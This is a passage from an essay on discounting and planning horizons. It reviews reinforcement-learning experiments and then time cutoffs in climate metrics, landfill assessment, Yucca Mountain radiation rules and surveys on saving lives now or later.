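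As the planning factor rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so a value in between often gives the lowest limit. But the formula is too loose to be used for choosing that value in practice. For ten states, two actions and a scoring factor of 0.99, even 50,000 observations of every action in every state guarantee only that the loss is below about 87, when the highest possible score is 100. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that the limit is lowest at a planning factor of 0 below 50,000 observations and at the full 0.99 above 900,000. The 50,000 figure appears to be a mistake, because with that many observations the limit is lowest at a factor of about 0.96, and it is lowest at 0 only below roughly a hundred observations. The first term also grows to infinity as the scoring factor approaches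 1, so this result, too, is no use to a planner who doesn't discount.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Every action could lead to five of the ten states, with random probabilities, and average rewards ranged from 0 to 1. The program built its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions. Each combination of state and action appeared only two or three times in 5 sequences, and about 25 times in 50. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 data sets for each world and amount of data, and always scored the program using a discount factor of 0.99.

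The best planning factor was often below 0.99, and it rose as the program got more data. In a related test, raising the planning factor always improved the plan's score in the program's own model, but the plan's score in the real world first improved and then got worse, as one would expect from overfitting.

Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment with planning factors from 0 to 0.99 and found the same pattern. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) found it too in *POMRL*, and they also gave the program some accurate prior knowledge of the probabilities. When the program put more weight on this knowledge, its best planning factor was higher and its loss was smaller. They then studied programs that face a series of related tasks and suggested raising the planning factor slowly as experience accumulates, which a planner with pure time preference would have no reason to do.

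These experiments lower a discount factor, but more recent work has varied a cutoff directly. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a program that controls simulated machines with a learned model and a moving cutoff. When only the cutoff changed, the program did best at 6 to 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 8.8 to 85.8 percent lower than at the usual setting of six, and planning took three to five times as long. A later cutoff let the program anticipate more, but its prediction errors also built up.

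Language models have a similar difficulty. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model tested gave fewer correct answers when it had to plan its next three actions instead of one, even when it was given the results of its earlier actions. This is evidence that planning further ahead is harder, but it doesn't show whether a program that planned only one action at a time would achieve more in the end.

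A more accurate model doesn't always have a longer best horizon, either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model on a navigation task called TwoRoom. The version with the worst predictions one step ahead was by far the best at planning over a long horizon. It succeeded in 23 episodes where one of the other versions failed, and failed in only 2 where that version succeeded. The more accurate versions may have led the planner to choose extreme movements, which it did not penalise until the end of its horizon. But the versions also differed in how much recent history they used, and three are too few to tell which difference mattered. Next-step accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose a planning horizon.

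### The same protection without discounting

Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer studied short-sighted planning before Jiang and colleagues did. According to Arumugam and colleagues, their 2008 paper gave the first limits on the error from using a discount factor lower than the real one, and examined when a lower factor improves a plan based on an approximate model. They also noted that a lower factor acts as a form of regularization, which means deliberately constraining a program so that it doesn't fit limited data too closely.

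Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly what the restraint is for a common method called temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate V of the future reward from each state. After each step it receives a reward r, reaches a new state with estimate V′, and corrects V in proportion to

r + p × V′ − V

where p is the planning factor. Multiplying this by s/p, where s is the scoring factor, gives

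(s/p) × r + s × V′ − V − [(s − p)/p] × V

The first three terms are the correction for a program that uses the full scoring factor and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls every estimate towards zero, and pulls large estimates most. With s = 0.99 and p = 0.9, the program multiplies rewards by 1.1 and adds a pull equal to 10 percent of the estimate. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 is therefore the same as keeping it at 0.99, increasing the rewards and pulling estimates towards zero, except that the size of each correction also changes.

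To test when a lower planning factor helps, Amit and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds on a four-by-four grid and scored the program's estimates using a factor of 0.99. Lowering the planning factor improved the estimates considerably when data were scarce. It helped more when the program had visited all the squares about equally often, and when it moved slowly between parts of the grid, so that a short record covered less of the world. The pull acts only when the program visits a state, so it has little effect on estimates for rarely visited states and none on estimates for states the program has never visited. A short horizon may therefore give the least protection where the program has the least data.

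Amit and colleagues also tried a standard penalty on large estimates while leaving the discount factor at 0.99, and on the grids this worked about as well as discounting. Arumugam and colleagues found two more substitutes. In one, the program planned as if some of its future actions would be random, which made it harder to tailor a plan to quirks of the model. The results closely mirrored those for discounting. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data grew.

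The other substitute restricted the size of the neural network that chose the actions. Arumugam and colleagues tested it on Lunar Lander, a game in which a program lands a spacecraft. They trained a model on 40,000 episodes of the game, then used the model to train networks with 1 to 2,000 units in their middle layer. Scores in the model kept rising with network size, but scores in the game itself fell beyond about 250 units.

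These substitutes weaken the practical case for discounting. A planner whose model may contain errors can limit the complexity of its plans or penalise suspiciously large estimates, and still give later rewards full weight. Discounting is often more convenient, because the programmer only has to change one number. But a council that said its data forced it to ignore year 51 would have to explain why it couldn't guard against mistakes in some other way.

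### Rewards that take time

Short planning does the most harm when a program must accept a loss now for a benefit much later. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) illustrates this with a walker on a grid that loses 1 unit per step until it reaches a wall, but only half a unit per step in a puddle on the way. With a planning factor below about 0.7, the walker stays in the puddle and ends up with −11 units, whereas walking to the wall would have left it with −6.5.

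They also trained a program to control Hopper, a simulated robot, for up to 1,000 steps. Unlike most of these experiments, this one used a scoring factor of 1, so a reward at the last step counted as much as one at the first. The table gives the average scores from five training runs at each planning factor.

| Planning factor | Ordinary rewards | Substitute rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 | 801 |
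| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |

With ordinary rewards, the program did best at a planning factor of 0.99, even though all steps were weighted equally in the score. At a factor of 1, which means no discounting, training became unstable and the average score fell by more than half. This is good evidence that discounting can be useful to someone who counts every step equally. But the useful range was narrow, and a factor of 0.9 produced a much worse result than no discounting.

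Tessler and Mannor's remedy was to change the rewards. If a program discounts at 0.98, for example, its programmer can multiply the reward at step 50 by 2.75 to cancel the discount. In the Hopper experiment, a second network learned substitute rewards intended to make action sequences with higher undiscounted totals also score higher after discounting. Like an end-state value, these substitutes can give a short-horizon planner information about the distant future. They raised the average at every discount factor below 1, though results at 0.9 varied widely between runs.

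Information is another benefit that takes time. In July 2026, Cooper and Velasquez's *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* tested programs that could pay for information before making a final choice. In a diagnosis task, the program had to identify one of four conditions using two tests, each 80 percent accurate and costing 1 unit. A correct answer earned 10 units and a wrong one lost 50. In a prize task, the program could inspect four options for half a unit each before choosing one. The best option paid 10 units and the others paid 1.

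One program planned only for reward, while the other also counted a bonus for reducing its uncertainty. The table shows how often each chose correctly in 500 trials.

| Planning factor | Diagnosis, with bonus | Diagnosis, no bonus | Prize, with bonus | Prize, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 89.6% | 86.2% | 70.0% |
| 0.99 | 97.2% | 90.2% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
| 0.95 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
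| 0.90 | 86.4% | 88.0% | 59.2% | 64.0% |

At a factor of 0.99, the bonus raised success by 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task and 22 in the prize task. At 0.95, it raised success by 1 point in the diagnosis task and lowered it by 3 in the prize task. The 22-point figure slightly overstates the benefit, because the program without the bonus happened to do worse at 0.99 than at 1. The program with the bonus still cut its testing sharply when the factor dropped from 1 to 0.90, from an average of 9.7 tests to 5.8 in the diagnosis task and from 5.2 to 2.1 in the prize task.

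A likely reason is that, at a factor of 0.95, delaying a 10-unit prize by one step reduces its value to the program by half a unit, which roughly doubles the effective penalty for each inspection in the prize task. At 0.99, the delay reduces the value by only a tenth of a unit. In a third task, where only one kind of test was available, both programs succeeded at least 99 percent of the time at every factor.

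All these programs had exact models, so a short plan had no model errors to guard against. The experiment therefore measures a drawback of discounting without its main benefit. Still, it suggests that when planners shorten their horizon because they know too little, research can look like a waste, and they may then stay ignorant.

The problem is more extreme when goals are distant. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (October 2026), Zhou, Dong and Kao state that lowering the discount factor is not feasible when a task is long and rewards are rare. They say this while reviewing earlier work and don't test it, but a calculation supports it. If the only reward is for reaching a goal 1,000 steps away, a planning factor of 0.95 gives that reward a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³, so a step toward the goal has almost the same value as a wasted one. With a factor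 of 0.999, the weight is 0.37.

In their own experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that training with long horizons can make programs perform worse. They trained programs on recorded movements, using later points in the recordings as goals, and then had a perfect planner guide each program through a task by setting one nearby goal after another. Programs that only imitated the recordings were much worse at reaching these nearby goals if their training had included distant ones. The decline was smaller for programs that also learned from rewards. They explain that a distant goal gives little information about what to do next. For example, a robot can put three cubes in place in six different orders, so the finished arrangement doesn't show which cube it should pick up first.

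Their solution was to train one program only on nearby goals, then use it to teach a second program, with distant goals, which features of a situation to respond to. On a task with three cubes, this raised the success rate from 4 percent to 30 percent. The short horizon helped with training, but the researchers still judged the second program by whether it reached the final goal.

### Choosing the score

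In all these experiments, the researchers decided how much weight to give later rewards before the program took its first step. A different weight can reverse the result. In the earlier example of 1 unit now against 0.02 units at every later step, if the prediction is correct, the far-sighted program made the right choice under a scoring factor of 0.99, but the short-sighted program did under a factor of 0.9. More data about the world would not show which factor to use, because both sides already agree about what will happen.

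The usual scoring factor of 0.99 is itself a steep discount. It gives a reward at step 500 a weight of less than 0.7 percent, so a program could ruin everything after that step and hardly lower its score. This is appropriate if the factor stands for a real chance at each step that the process will end. Otherwise, an experiment scored at 0.99 can't show that short planning is safe for someone who cares as much about step 500 as about step 1. Hopper's undiscounted score avoids this problem, but only for a task that ends after 1,000 steps.

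The scores also add up rewards to a single program, which can make up for a loss at one step with a gain at another. People alive at different times can't offset their own losses with each other's gains. If a fifty-year plan raises a village's total welfare by helping current residents and poisoning their successors, the successors can still object to the plan despite its higher score.

The experiments therefore support using a short horizon as a way to reach a goal that the planner has chosen for other reasons. To rely on them, a council would have to judge its plans by their effects on everyone, including people after year 50, and have evidence that planning for fifty years does better by that standard than planning for longer. If the council counted only effects up to year 50, the test would be worthless, because with an accurate model a fifty-year plan would always score at least as well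 as a longer one, whatever happened to people in year 51.

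## Public rules that stop counting at a date

Governments and professional bodies have built time cutoffs into rules for comparing greenhouse gases, assessing landfills and licensing nuclear waste sites. Critics have treated these cutoffs as hidden discount rates, and one can often calculate a rate that would lead to the same decision. Understanding what that rate represents requires examining the reasons officials gave and whether they fit the date chosen.

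### An exchange rate for greenhouse gases

A government that limits several greenhouse gases together needs a way to compare them. The usual measure is the global warming potential, which divides the extra heat that a kilogram of a gas traps over a chosen number of years, H, by the figure for carbon dioxide:

global warming potential = heat trapped by 1 kg of the gas up to year H / heat trapped by 1 kg of carbon dioxide up to year H

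Both sums have a cutoff at year H, which is usually 100 years away.

The choice of H matters most for methane, because methane breaks down quickly while much carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. In *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, Sarofim and Giordano (2018) calculate that after a century a release of methane traps 0.04 percent as much heat as it did at first, compared with 22 percent for carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane therefore counts as about 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but only about 28 over 100 years.

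Suppose a gas company can spend the same money on stopping a leak of one tonne of methane or on avoiding 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It should stop the leak if the horizon is 20 years, but cut carbon dioxide if the horizon is 100 years. Stopping the leak mainly helps people over the next few decades, while cutting carbon dioxide helps people for much longer, since half of carbon dioxide's peak effect on temperature remains after a century.

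The 100-year horizon has no precise scientific basis. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, used horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years in its first assessment. Sarofim and Giordano suggest that 100 years became standard partly because it was the middle of the three. They also quote a later IPCC assessment, which found no scientific argument for preferring 100 years.

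In *A unifying framework for metrics for aggregating the climate effect*, Tol and colleagues (2012) derive the global warming potential from a full comparison of climate damages by making four simplifications. The planner sets the discount rate to zero, stops counting damage at year H, treats damage as proportional to trapped heat, and assumes the amounts of gas already in the air stay constant. They suggest a planner might set the rate to zero because discounting seems unethical or the right rate is too controversial, and might stop at H because the far future is very uncertain.

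A planner who rejects even a slight discount on future people's welfare but stops counting after year 100 gives people in year 101 no weight at all. Ignoring later effects because they are uncertain would be harmless only if they cancelled out in expectation, and there is little reason to expect the extra warming to do as much good as harm.

### Finding the matching rate

To work out which discount rates correspond to these horizons, Sarofim and Giordano compared a release of 28.3 million tonnes of methane, enough to raise its concentration by ten parts per billion, with a release of the same mass of carbon dioxide. For each later year, they calculated how much of each gas remained, how much heat it trapped and how much it warmed the planet.

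They then assumed that climate damage, as a share of world output, rises with the square of the warming, so an extra tenth of a degree does more damage when the planet is hotter. They multiplied that share by world output to get the damage in dollars for each year up to 2500. Finally, they discounted these damages, added them up for each gas, and divided the methane total by the carbon dioxide total.

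At a discount rate of 3 percent, a tonne of methane does 24.8 times as much damage as a tonne of carbon dioxide. A global warming potential with a horizon of about 120 years gives the same figure, so this horizon matches a rate of 3 percent. The calculation was repeated for rates from 0.5 to 15 percent.

Because several inputs are uncertain, Sarofim and Giordano tried 972 combinations and treated each as equally likely. They used four paths for future emissions and three values each for economic growth, the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases, the steepness of the damage curve, the planet's present energy imbalance, and the temperature at which damage begins. The table gives the median result, with the range of the middle half of results in brackets.

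| Calculation | Horizon | Matching discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 100 years | 3.3% (2.7 to 4.1) |
| Main calculation | 20 years | 12.6% (11.1 to 14.6) |
| World output never grows | 100 years | 1.2% (1.0 to 1.9) |
| No damages counted after 100 years | 100 years | 2.6% (1.5 to 3.5) |
| Rate depends on growth, with pure time preference of 0.01% | 135 years | Averages 5% over the first 30 years and 1.5% overall |

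These are consumption discount rates, since they apply to damages in dollars. In the main calculation, world output grows by about 2.5 percent a year this century, so the same warming does more damage in dollars later. A planner needs a fairly high discount rate to offset this growth and get the same answer as the 100-year cutoff. Without growth, the matching rate is 1.2 percent, close to the 1.0 percent that comes from matching total weights.

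The last row matters most for the moral question. For that row, Sarofim and Giordano used Ramsey's formula and set pure time preference to almost zero. The matching horizon was 135 years with their central growth forecast and 90 years with faster growth. A government that gave people at every date almost equal weight could therefore value methane at close to its 100-year potential, because it expected later people to be richer.

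Such a government could not adopt the cutoff for every decision. The potential sets only the exchange rate between gases, and the damages left out of both sums partly offset each other. If the government used the same cutoff to decide how much carbon dioxide to allow in total, it would leave out all the harm after year 100, with nothing to offset the omission.

Sometimes no horizon matches even the exchange rate between gases that a discount rate implies. Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertiliser and animal waste, lasts about 121 years in the air, and its global warming potential hardly changes with the horizon. At a discount rate of 3 percent, no horizon makes the potential as high as the ratio of damages. The closest is 52 years, and the 20-year and 100-year potentials are both about 15 percent too low. A single horizon therefore can't represent a single discount rate across all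 gases.

Other estimates of the rate for the 100-year horizon vary with their assumptions about damage. Sarofim and Giordano cite an earlier estimate of 1.75 percent by Jan Fuglestvedt and colleagues, who did not make damages grow with world output. Mallapragada and Mignone (2019), in *A theoretical basis for the equivalence between physical and economic climate metrics*, use a different method that doesn't require damage to rise linearly with temperature. They find that a 100-year horizon corresponds to a rate of about 3 percent and a 20-year horizon to 7 percent or more. The two pairs of researchers therefore agree closely on the 100-year rate, but the 20-year rate is much less certain.

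### What supporters of a short horizon want

The calculated rate of 12.6 percent applies to money in a growing economy, so it can't be read directly as the weight on a future person's welfare, even though it looks like extreme indifference to the future. Sarofim and Giordano say it is higher than any rate used in published climate analyses. Skeptical Science's *Using a 20-year period for comparing methane to CO2* makes a similar objection and explains a 12 percent rate by considering a climate impact on a person alive in 100 years.

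People who favour the 20-year horizon may care a great deal about later generations. Some of them want to cut methane quickly because they fear that rapid warming will push the climate past a tipping point, causing damage that would be hard to reverse and would hurt later generations most. They would do better to count the damage from tipping points directly, since a 20-year cutoff leaves out most of the harm they want to prevent. But their choice of horizon is no evidence that they care less about people born after year 20.

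Empirical assumptions about the climate can also shorten the matching horizon, even when the discount rate stays the same. Sarofim and Giordano added damages that depend on how fast the planet warms. This made little difference in most cases, but on the lowest-emissions path, the horizon that matched a 3 percent discount rate fell from 94 years to 54.

Researchers can also introduce a second cutoff when they test the first. Sarofim and Giordano describe a study by Maarten van den Berg and colleagues that compared the cost of meeting a climate target using global warming potentials with different horizons. Costs with the 20-year and 100-year potentials were within 4 percent of each other, while the 500-year potential raised costs by 18 percent. But the model stopped in 2100, so it left out most of the years a 500-year horizon is meant to protect. It therefore missed much of the benefit of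 cutting long-lived gases, especially from cuts made late in the century, and was bound to make the longer horizon look worse.

The IPCC describes the 100-year potential as widely used in climate policy, and *Climate change metrics* (Zieger, Lecompte and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is a common way to measure the carbon footprints of products. The paper calls the horizon a value judgement and recommends reporting the heat trapped over 20, 100 and 500 years, along with graphs that follow a product's effects for up to 600 years. If a building material looks better than an alternative at 20 years but worse at 500, the buyer can then see that the choice depends on how much the later years count.

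### Metals that leach for thousands of years

A cutoff date changes the exchange rate between greenhouse gases by a factor of about three, but it can remove almost all of the largest source of harm from an assessment of landfills. When slag from burned household waste is put in a landfill, rainwater slowly washes heavy metals out of it into the groundwater. Hellweg and colleagues used a geochemical model to follow cadmium and copper from the 200 grams of slag left by burning one kilogram of typical Swiss waste. In the model, the metals leached for thousands of years.

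They measured the harm in ecopoints, using a Swiss scoring method in which each extra gram counts for more if the water is already polluted. Nobody knows how polluted the water will be, so they considered one future that continues present trends, one with heavy use of metals, and one in which people use far less. The next table gives the range of scores per kilogram of waste.

| Metal | No discounting | Discounted at 1% a year | Counting only the first 100 years |
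|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmium | 210 to 8,100 | 2 to 6 | At most 16 |
| Copper | 4,000 to 14 million | 19 to 42 | At most 114 |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the discounted scores. At 1 percent a year, an emission in the first century keeps at least 37 percent of its weight, so the full score for that century can be at most 2.7 times the discounted total. Copper's discounted total is 42, so its full score for the century is at most about 114.

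The rest of the waste-burning process, including transport and the incinerator's emissions, scores between 590 and 1,120 ecopoints. Without discounting, the copper alone therefore scores higher than the rest of the process in every scenario. A 100-year boundary excludes at least 96 percent of the harm from cadmium and copper. Together the two metals then score at most 130, and an assessor would conclude that the landfill hardly matters.

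Rates well below 1 percent also make a large difference over such long periods, so a rate that would barely affect a decision about a bridge can settle one about a landfill. An emission in year 4,000 keeps 67 percent of its weight at a rate of 0.01 percent a year, less than 2 percent at 0.1 percent, and practically none at 1 percent.

Newer incinerators can prevent much of the leaching but use more energy. If assessors stop at year 100, they count nearly all the extra energy and almost none of the reduction in leaching. Hellweg and colleagues report that in a comparison of waste treatments, the ranking depended entirely on the discount rate.

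The long forecast is uncertain, and the copper scores differ between scenarios by a factor of 3,500. Hellweg and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring method was already out of date, and they chose it because it simplified the calculation. But this uncertainty doesn't support the boundary, because copper outweighs the rest of the process even in the most favourable scenario. An assessor who doubted the scores could widen the range or use a better method, but would need a specific reason to replace them with zero.

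Hellweg and colleagues also point out that the boundary reverses common views about when discounting is acceptable. Many people accept some discounting within a single lifetime, and moral philosophers mostly object to discounting between generations. Assessors who use a 100-year boundary fully count effects in the first century, when the people affected include those who benefit from the incinerator, and then ignore everyone who lives later.

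### Paying later people for the damage

Discounting the metals could be defended on the ground that later damage is cheaper to compensate. Parfit accepted this argument as long as somebody really will pay. Hellweg and colleagues calculate that about 11,000 euros invested now at 2.3 percent a year would cover a landfill clean-up costing 1 million euros 200 years from now.

The argument is weaker if the metals do irreparable damage. Later people may be richer, and may therefore demand more money to accept polluted water. Hellweg and colleagues give an example in which the compensation demanded grows by 4.6 percent a year while invested money grows by 2.3 percent. Compensation worth 100 euros today would rise to about 806,000 euros after 200 years, but 100 euros invested today would grow to only about 9,400. To cover the compensation, the present generation would have to set aside more for later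 damage than for the same damage today, which amounts to a negative discount rate.

Hellweg and colleagues therefore think the overall rate for long-term damage should be close to zero and recommend testing rates slightly above and below it. The compensation argument does not support a 100-year boundary, because such a boundary implies that the present generation needs to set aside nothing for damage in year 101.

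### Ten thousand years at Yucca Mountain

The difference between a rule's implied discount rate and its purpose is clearer for nuclear waste, because American officials had to defend their cutoff in court. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas, as the only site to study for burying the country's spent nuclear fuel. Some of the waste would remain dangerous for a very long time. More than half of its neptunium-237 would still be there after two million years.

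The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a safety standard in 2001 that limited radiation doses for the first 10,000 years after burial. Someone living near the site with typical local habits could receive no more than 15 millirem a year from the waste, about a twentieth of the average American's natural exposure. For later years, the Department of Energy had to calculate and publish the highest expected dose, but no limit applied. The standard therefore gave officials no reason to refuse a licence because of later doses, even though they would know about them.

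Congress told the EPA in 1992 to base its standard on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit quotes that advice in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). The academy found "no scientific basis" for stopping at 10,000 years or any other date. It thought scientists could assess most of the site's geology for about a million years, and that the greatest risk might not come for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. It therefore recommended applying the standard at the time of greatest risk.

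The EPA gave five reasons for keeping the shorter period.

| The EPA's reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| It used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous materials | Consistency |
| Its general standards for nuclear waste used 10,000 years | Consistency |
| Many programmes abroad used 10,000 years | Consistency |
| Nobody had regulated radiation for so long, and a shorter period put more emphasis on design, which people can control | Precedent and practicality |
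| Forecasts of people's exposure become very uncertain | Limits of knowledge |

Only the last reason concerns what people can know. None of the five implies that a person living in year 10,001 matters less. The first three explain why the EPA might choose the same number as other regulators, but they don't justify the number itself, because the other rules could also stop too early.

The argument about design has some merit, because a repository that holds its waste securely for 10,000 years may also release less of it afterwards. But the rule didn't guarantee lower releases later. Engineers could have met the 2001 limit with containers that were certain to fail in year 10,001. The academy repeated an earlier warning that the time limit made compliance "rather easy".

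### Whether uncertainty explains the date

In *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), the EPA called uncertainty the overriding reason for its original cutoff. The agency doubted that computer models could be reliable enough over tens or hundreds of thousands of years. It also thought the academy had paid too little attention to changes in the climate and in how people live.

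These concerns are genuine, but they don't explain why the cutoff should be 10,000 years. The academy thought that nobody could predict human behaviour for more than a few centuries, which would suggest a much earlier cutoff. The EPA had already dealt with that problem by telling the Department of Energy to assume that society, technology and human biology stay as they are, and the department could have kept that assumption after year 10,000. The geology seemed predictable for about a million years, so the EPA's date fell between the two limits.

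Other countries faced similar uncertainty and chose different dates. According to the EPA, Sweden compared forecasts with a numerical limit for 1,000 years, Finland for at least several thousand, France for 10,000 and Switzerland for up to a million. Differences in rock and design might explain some of this variation, but it also suggests that regulators chose how to respond to uncertainty rather than finding a date after which nothing can be known.

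Some critics thought the EPA's period was too long. Hellweg and colleagues report substantial opposition to considering 10,000 years without discounting, partly because nobody knows what society will be like by then. The cutoff gave people in the distant future far more weight than ordinary discounting would. At 3 percent a year, a dose received in 1,000 years would have less than a trillionth of the weight of the same dose today, but the EPA's rule applied the full limit to it. A discount rate would have to be only about 0.01 percent a year to give the future the same total weight as a 10,000-year cutoff.

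In July 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year limit. Congress had required the EPA's standard to be "based upon and consistent with" the academy's advice, and the judges ruled that it wasn't, because the agency had openly rejected that advice. They did not find that the EPA had wronged future people or that 15 millirem was unsafe. They added that the case might have been very different if the EPA had started from the academy's recommendation and adjusted it for policy reasons. Congress could also have changed the law to allow the shorter period.

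### A million years with a looser limit

The EPA responded in 2005 by proposing to extend the standard to a million years. It kept the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years but proposed 350 millirem after that. Many people objected that the higher limit was unfair to later generations. The EPA's final rule in 2008 reduced the later limit to 100 millirem. Gitlin (2008), in *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, described the rule as the federal government's first attempt to regulate public health so far ahead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the 100-millirem limit for licensing in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009).

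The two limits imply a relative weight for earlier and later doses, although a safety limit isn't itself a weight in a sum. After year 10,000, a dose must be almost seven times as large to break the rule, as though each millirem had 15 percent of its earlier weight. A constant discount rate of only 0.019 percent a year would produce the same drop over 10,000 years. Under the EPA's rule, the whole drop comes at once, and then the limit stays the same for 990,000 years.

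| Yearly dose from the repository | Year 9,999 | Year 10,001, 2001 rule | Year 10,001, 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 millirem | Allowed | No limit | Allowed |
| 50 millirem | Not allowed | No limit | Allowed |
| 200 millirem | Not allowed | No limit | Not allowed |

The EPA defended the looser limit partly by pointing out that regulators already use 100 millirem a year to protect the public. International bodies recommend it as a ceiling for a person's total exposure from man-made sources, apart from medical treatment and certain other cases. This is good evidence that the limit gives later people meaningful protection, but not that it treats them equally, since the EPA set a stricter limit for the same repository during the first 10,000 years. The agency also assigned the entire 100 millirem to Yucca Mountain because it judged other nearby sources negligible. That assumption could fail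 if later people build other sources in the area.

The agency's other defence again appealed to uncertainty, arguing that distant forecasts were too rough to test against a limit as low as 15 millirem. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which advises governments on radiation safety, had similarly suggested in 2007 that uncertainty might justify giving less weight to doses in the distant future.

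Parfit's distinction between the accuracy of a prediction and the importance of what it predicts also applies here. Suppose engineers are equally unsure about two forecasts of a 50-millirem dose, one for year 9,999 and one for year 10,001. The EPA's rule forbids the first dose and allows the second, although the people exposed would face the same expected harm. The rule already requires the Department of Energy to average its results over many possible futures, so loosening the limit to allow for the model's uncertainties counts them twice. The EPA could answer that the model leaves out other errors, but these could make the true dose higher as well as lower, and a cautious regulator might respond by tightening the limit.

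Robert Fri, who had chaired the academy's committee, made a better argument in personal testimony to the Senate in 2006. The standard protects an imagined resident who uses water from the most contaminated part of the area. Applying the 15-millirem limit while also assuming that someone will live there throughout a million years could be too cautious. If so, the most direct remedy would be to estimate how likely people are to live there and use the water, both before and after year 10,000.

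Forecasters can also bring back a cutoff through what they leave out of their models. The EPA's 2005 proposal would have let the Department of Energy omit some slow processes if they had no significant effect in the first 10,000 years. Critics objected that some of these processes might matter later. The agency recognised this danger for corrosion, which does little damage at first but is certain to weaken the containers eventually, and proposed requiring the department to include it. Without that exception, the department could have calculated doses for a million years while omitting a main reason the containers would fail.

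The 2008 rule also left one 10,000-year cutoff in place, on the separate limits for groundwater contamination near the repository. The EPA declined many requests to extend these limits, arguing that the court's decision concerned the academy's advice about doses to individuals and that the academy had given no such advice about groundwater. The groundwater standard therefore still implies an infinite discount rate for contamination after year 10,000.

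## What surveys show about why people favour earlier lives

The officials who set cutoffs for greenhouse gases and nuclear waste rarely claimed that later people matter less. Members of the public may think so, and some economists argue that governments should respect their view. Surveys can measure how much weight people give to later lives, but it is harder to find out whether a low weight comes from pure time preference or from a belief about the future, such as that medicine will improve.

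### Saving lives now or later

The best-known evidence comes from telephone surveys of about 2,600 American households in 1990 and 1991, reported in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994). In a typical question, pollution will kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now unless the government acts. The government can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes, one that saves the 100 people now and one that saves the 200 people later. After each answer, the interviewers usually changed the number of later lives to make the rejected programme more attractive, and asked again. Other households were asked about delays of 5, 10, 50 or 100 years.

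The table shows how many later lives the median respondent considered equal to one life now, and the constant discount rate this implies. The last column gives the share of people who still chose the present-day programme when the later one would save many times more lives.

| Delay | Later lives equal to one now | Yearly discount rate | Still chose the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% | 18%, against 37 times as many lives |
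| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% | 28%, against 49 times as many |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% | 38%, against 40 times as many |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% | 44%, against up to 150 times as many |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% | 47%, against 70 times as many |

The discount rate falls as the delay grows, as it does with hyperbolic weights. But a life saved in five years counts for less than half as much as one saved now, and after that the median answers imply rates of only about 2 to 6 percent a year. These later figures are rough because different people answered for different delays. Favouring one's own generation can't explain the early drop, since most of the people a programme would save in five years are already alive.

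About 10 percent of respondents chose the later programme even when it would save fewer lives. Some of them mentioned a responsibility to future generations.

The national survey also asked people to choose between a $10,000 lottery prize now and a larger one later. Over five years, the median discount rate for money was 20 percent, close to the rate for lives. People who insisted on taking the money immediately also tended to discount lives more. Their answers about lives may therefore partly reflect general impatience rather than a considered view of what a stranger's life is worth.

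### The reasons people gave

In two of the three surveys, interviewers asked people who had chosen the present both times to explain why in their own words.

| Reason | Delays of 5 and 10 years | Delays of 25 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology will provide ways to save people later | 23% | 31% |
| People should live day by day | 21% | 32% |
| The future is uncertain | 11% | 15% |
| The problem should be solved now | 10% | – |
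| The respondent or their family might benefit | 7% | 7% |
| Saving lives now means more lives later | 5% | 3% |
| Other reasons, or don't know | 23% | 12% |

At the longer delays, almost half of these people mentioned technology or uncertainty. Both reasons concern whether the later deaths will happen or whether the programme will prevent them, and neither implies that the deaths would matter less. Parfit allowed for this kind of reason when he imagined a future remedy for radiation sickness. A few people said that saving lives now means more lives later, which counts future people as a reason to favour the present programme. The answer "live day by day" comes closest to pure time preference, but some people may have meant only that nobody can plan so far ahead.

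Cropper and colleagues suspected that people who mentioned technology weren't answering the intended question, which said that the later victims would die unless the government acted. They also considered that these people might have thought future generations should look after themselves, which would be a view about who is responsible for preventing the deaths.

An earlier report on the first two surveys, *Discounting Human Lives* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1991), gives results with and without the technological optimists. In the Maryland survey, 47 percent of those who chose the present both times picked "lives in the future will be saved some other way" from a list of reasons. Leaving out such optimists lowered the average discount rate from about 8 percent to 6.5 percent for a 25-year delay, and from about 3 percent to 2.7 percent for a century.

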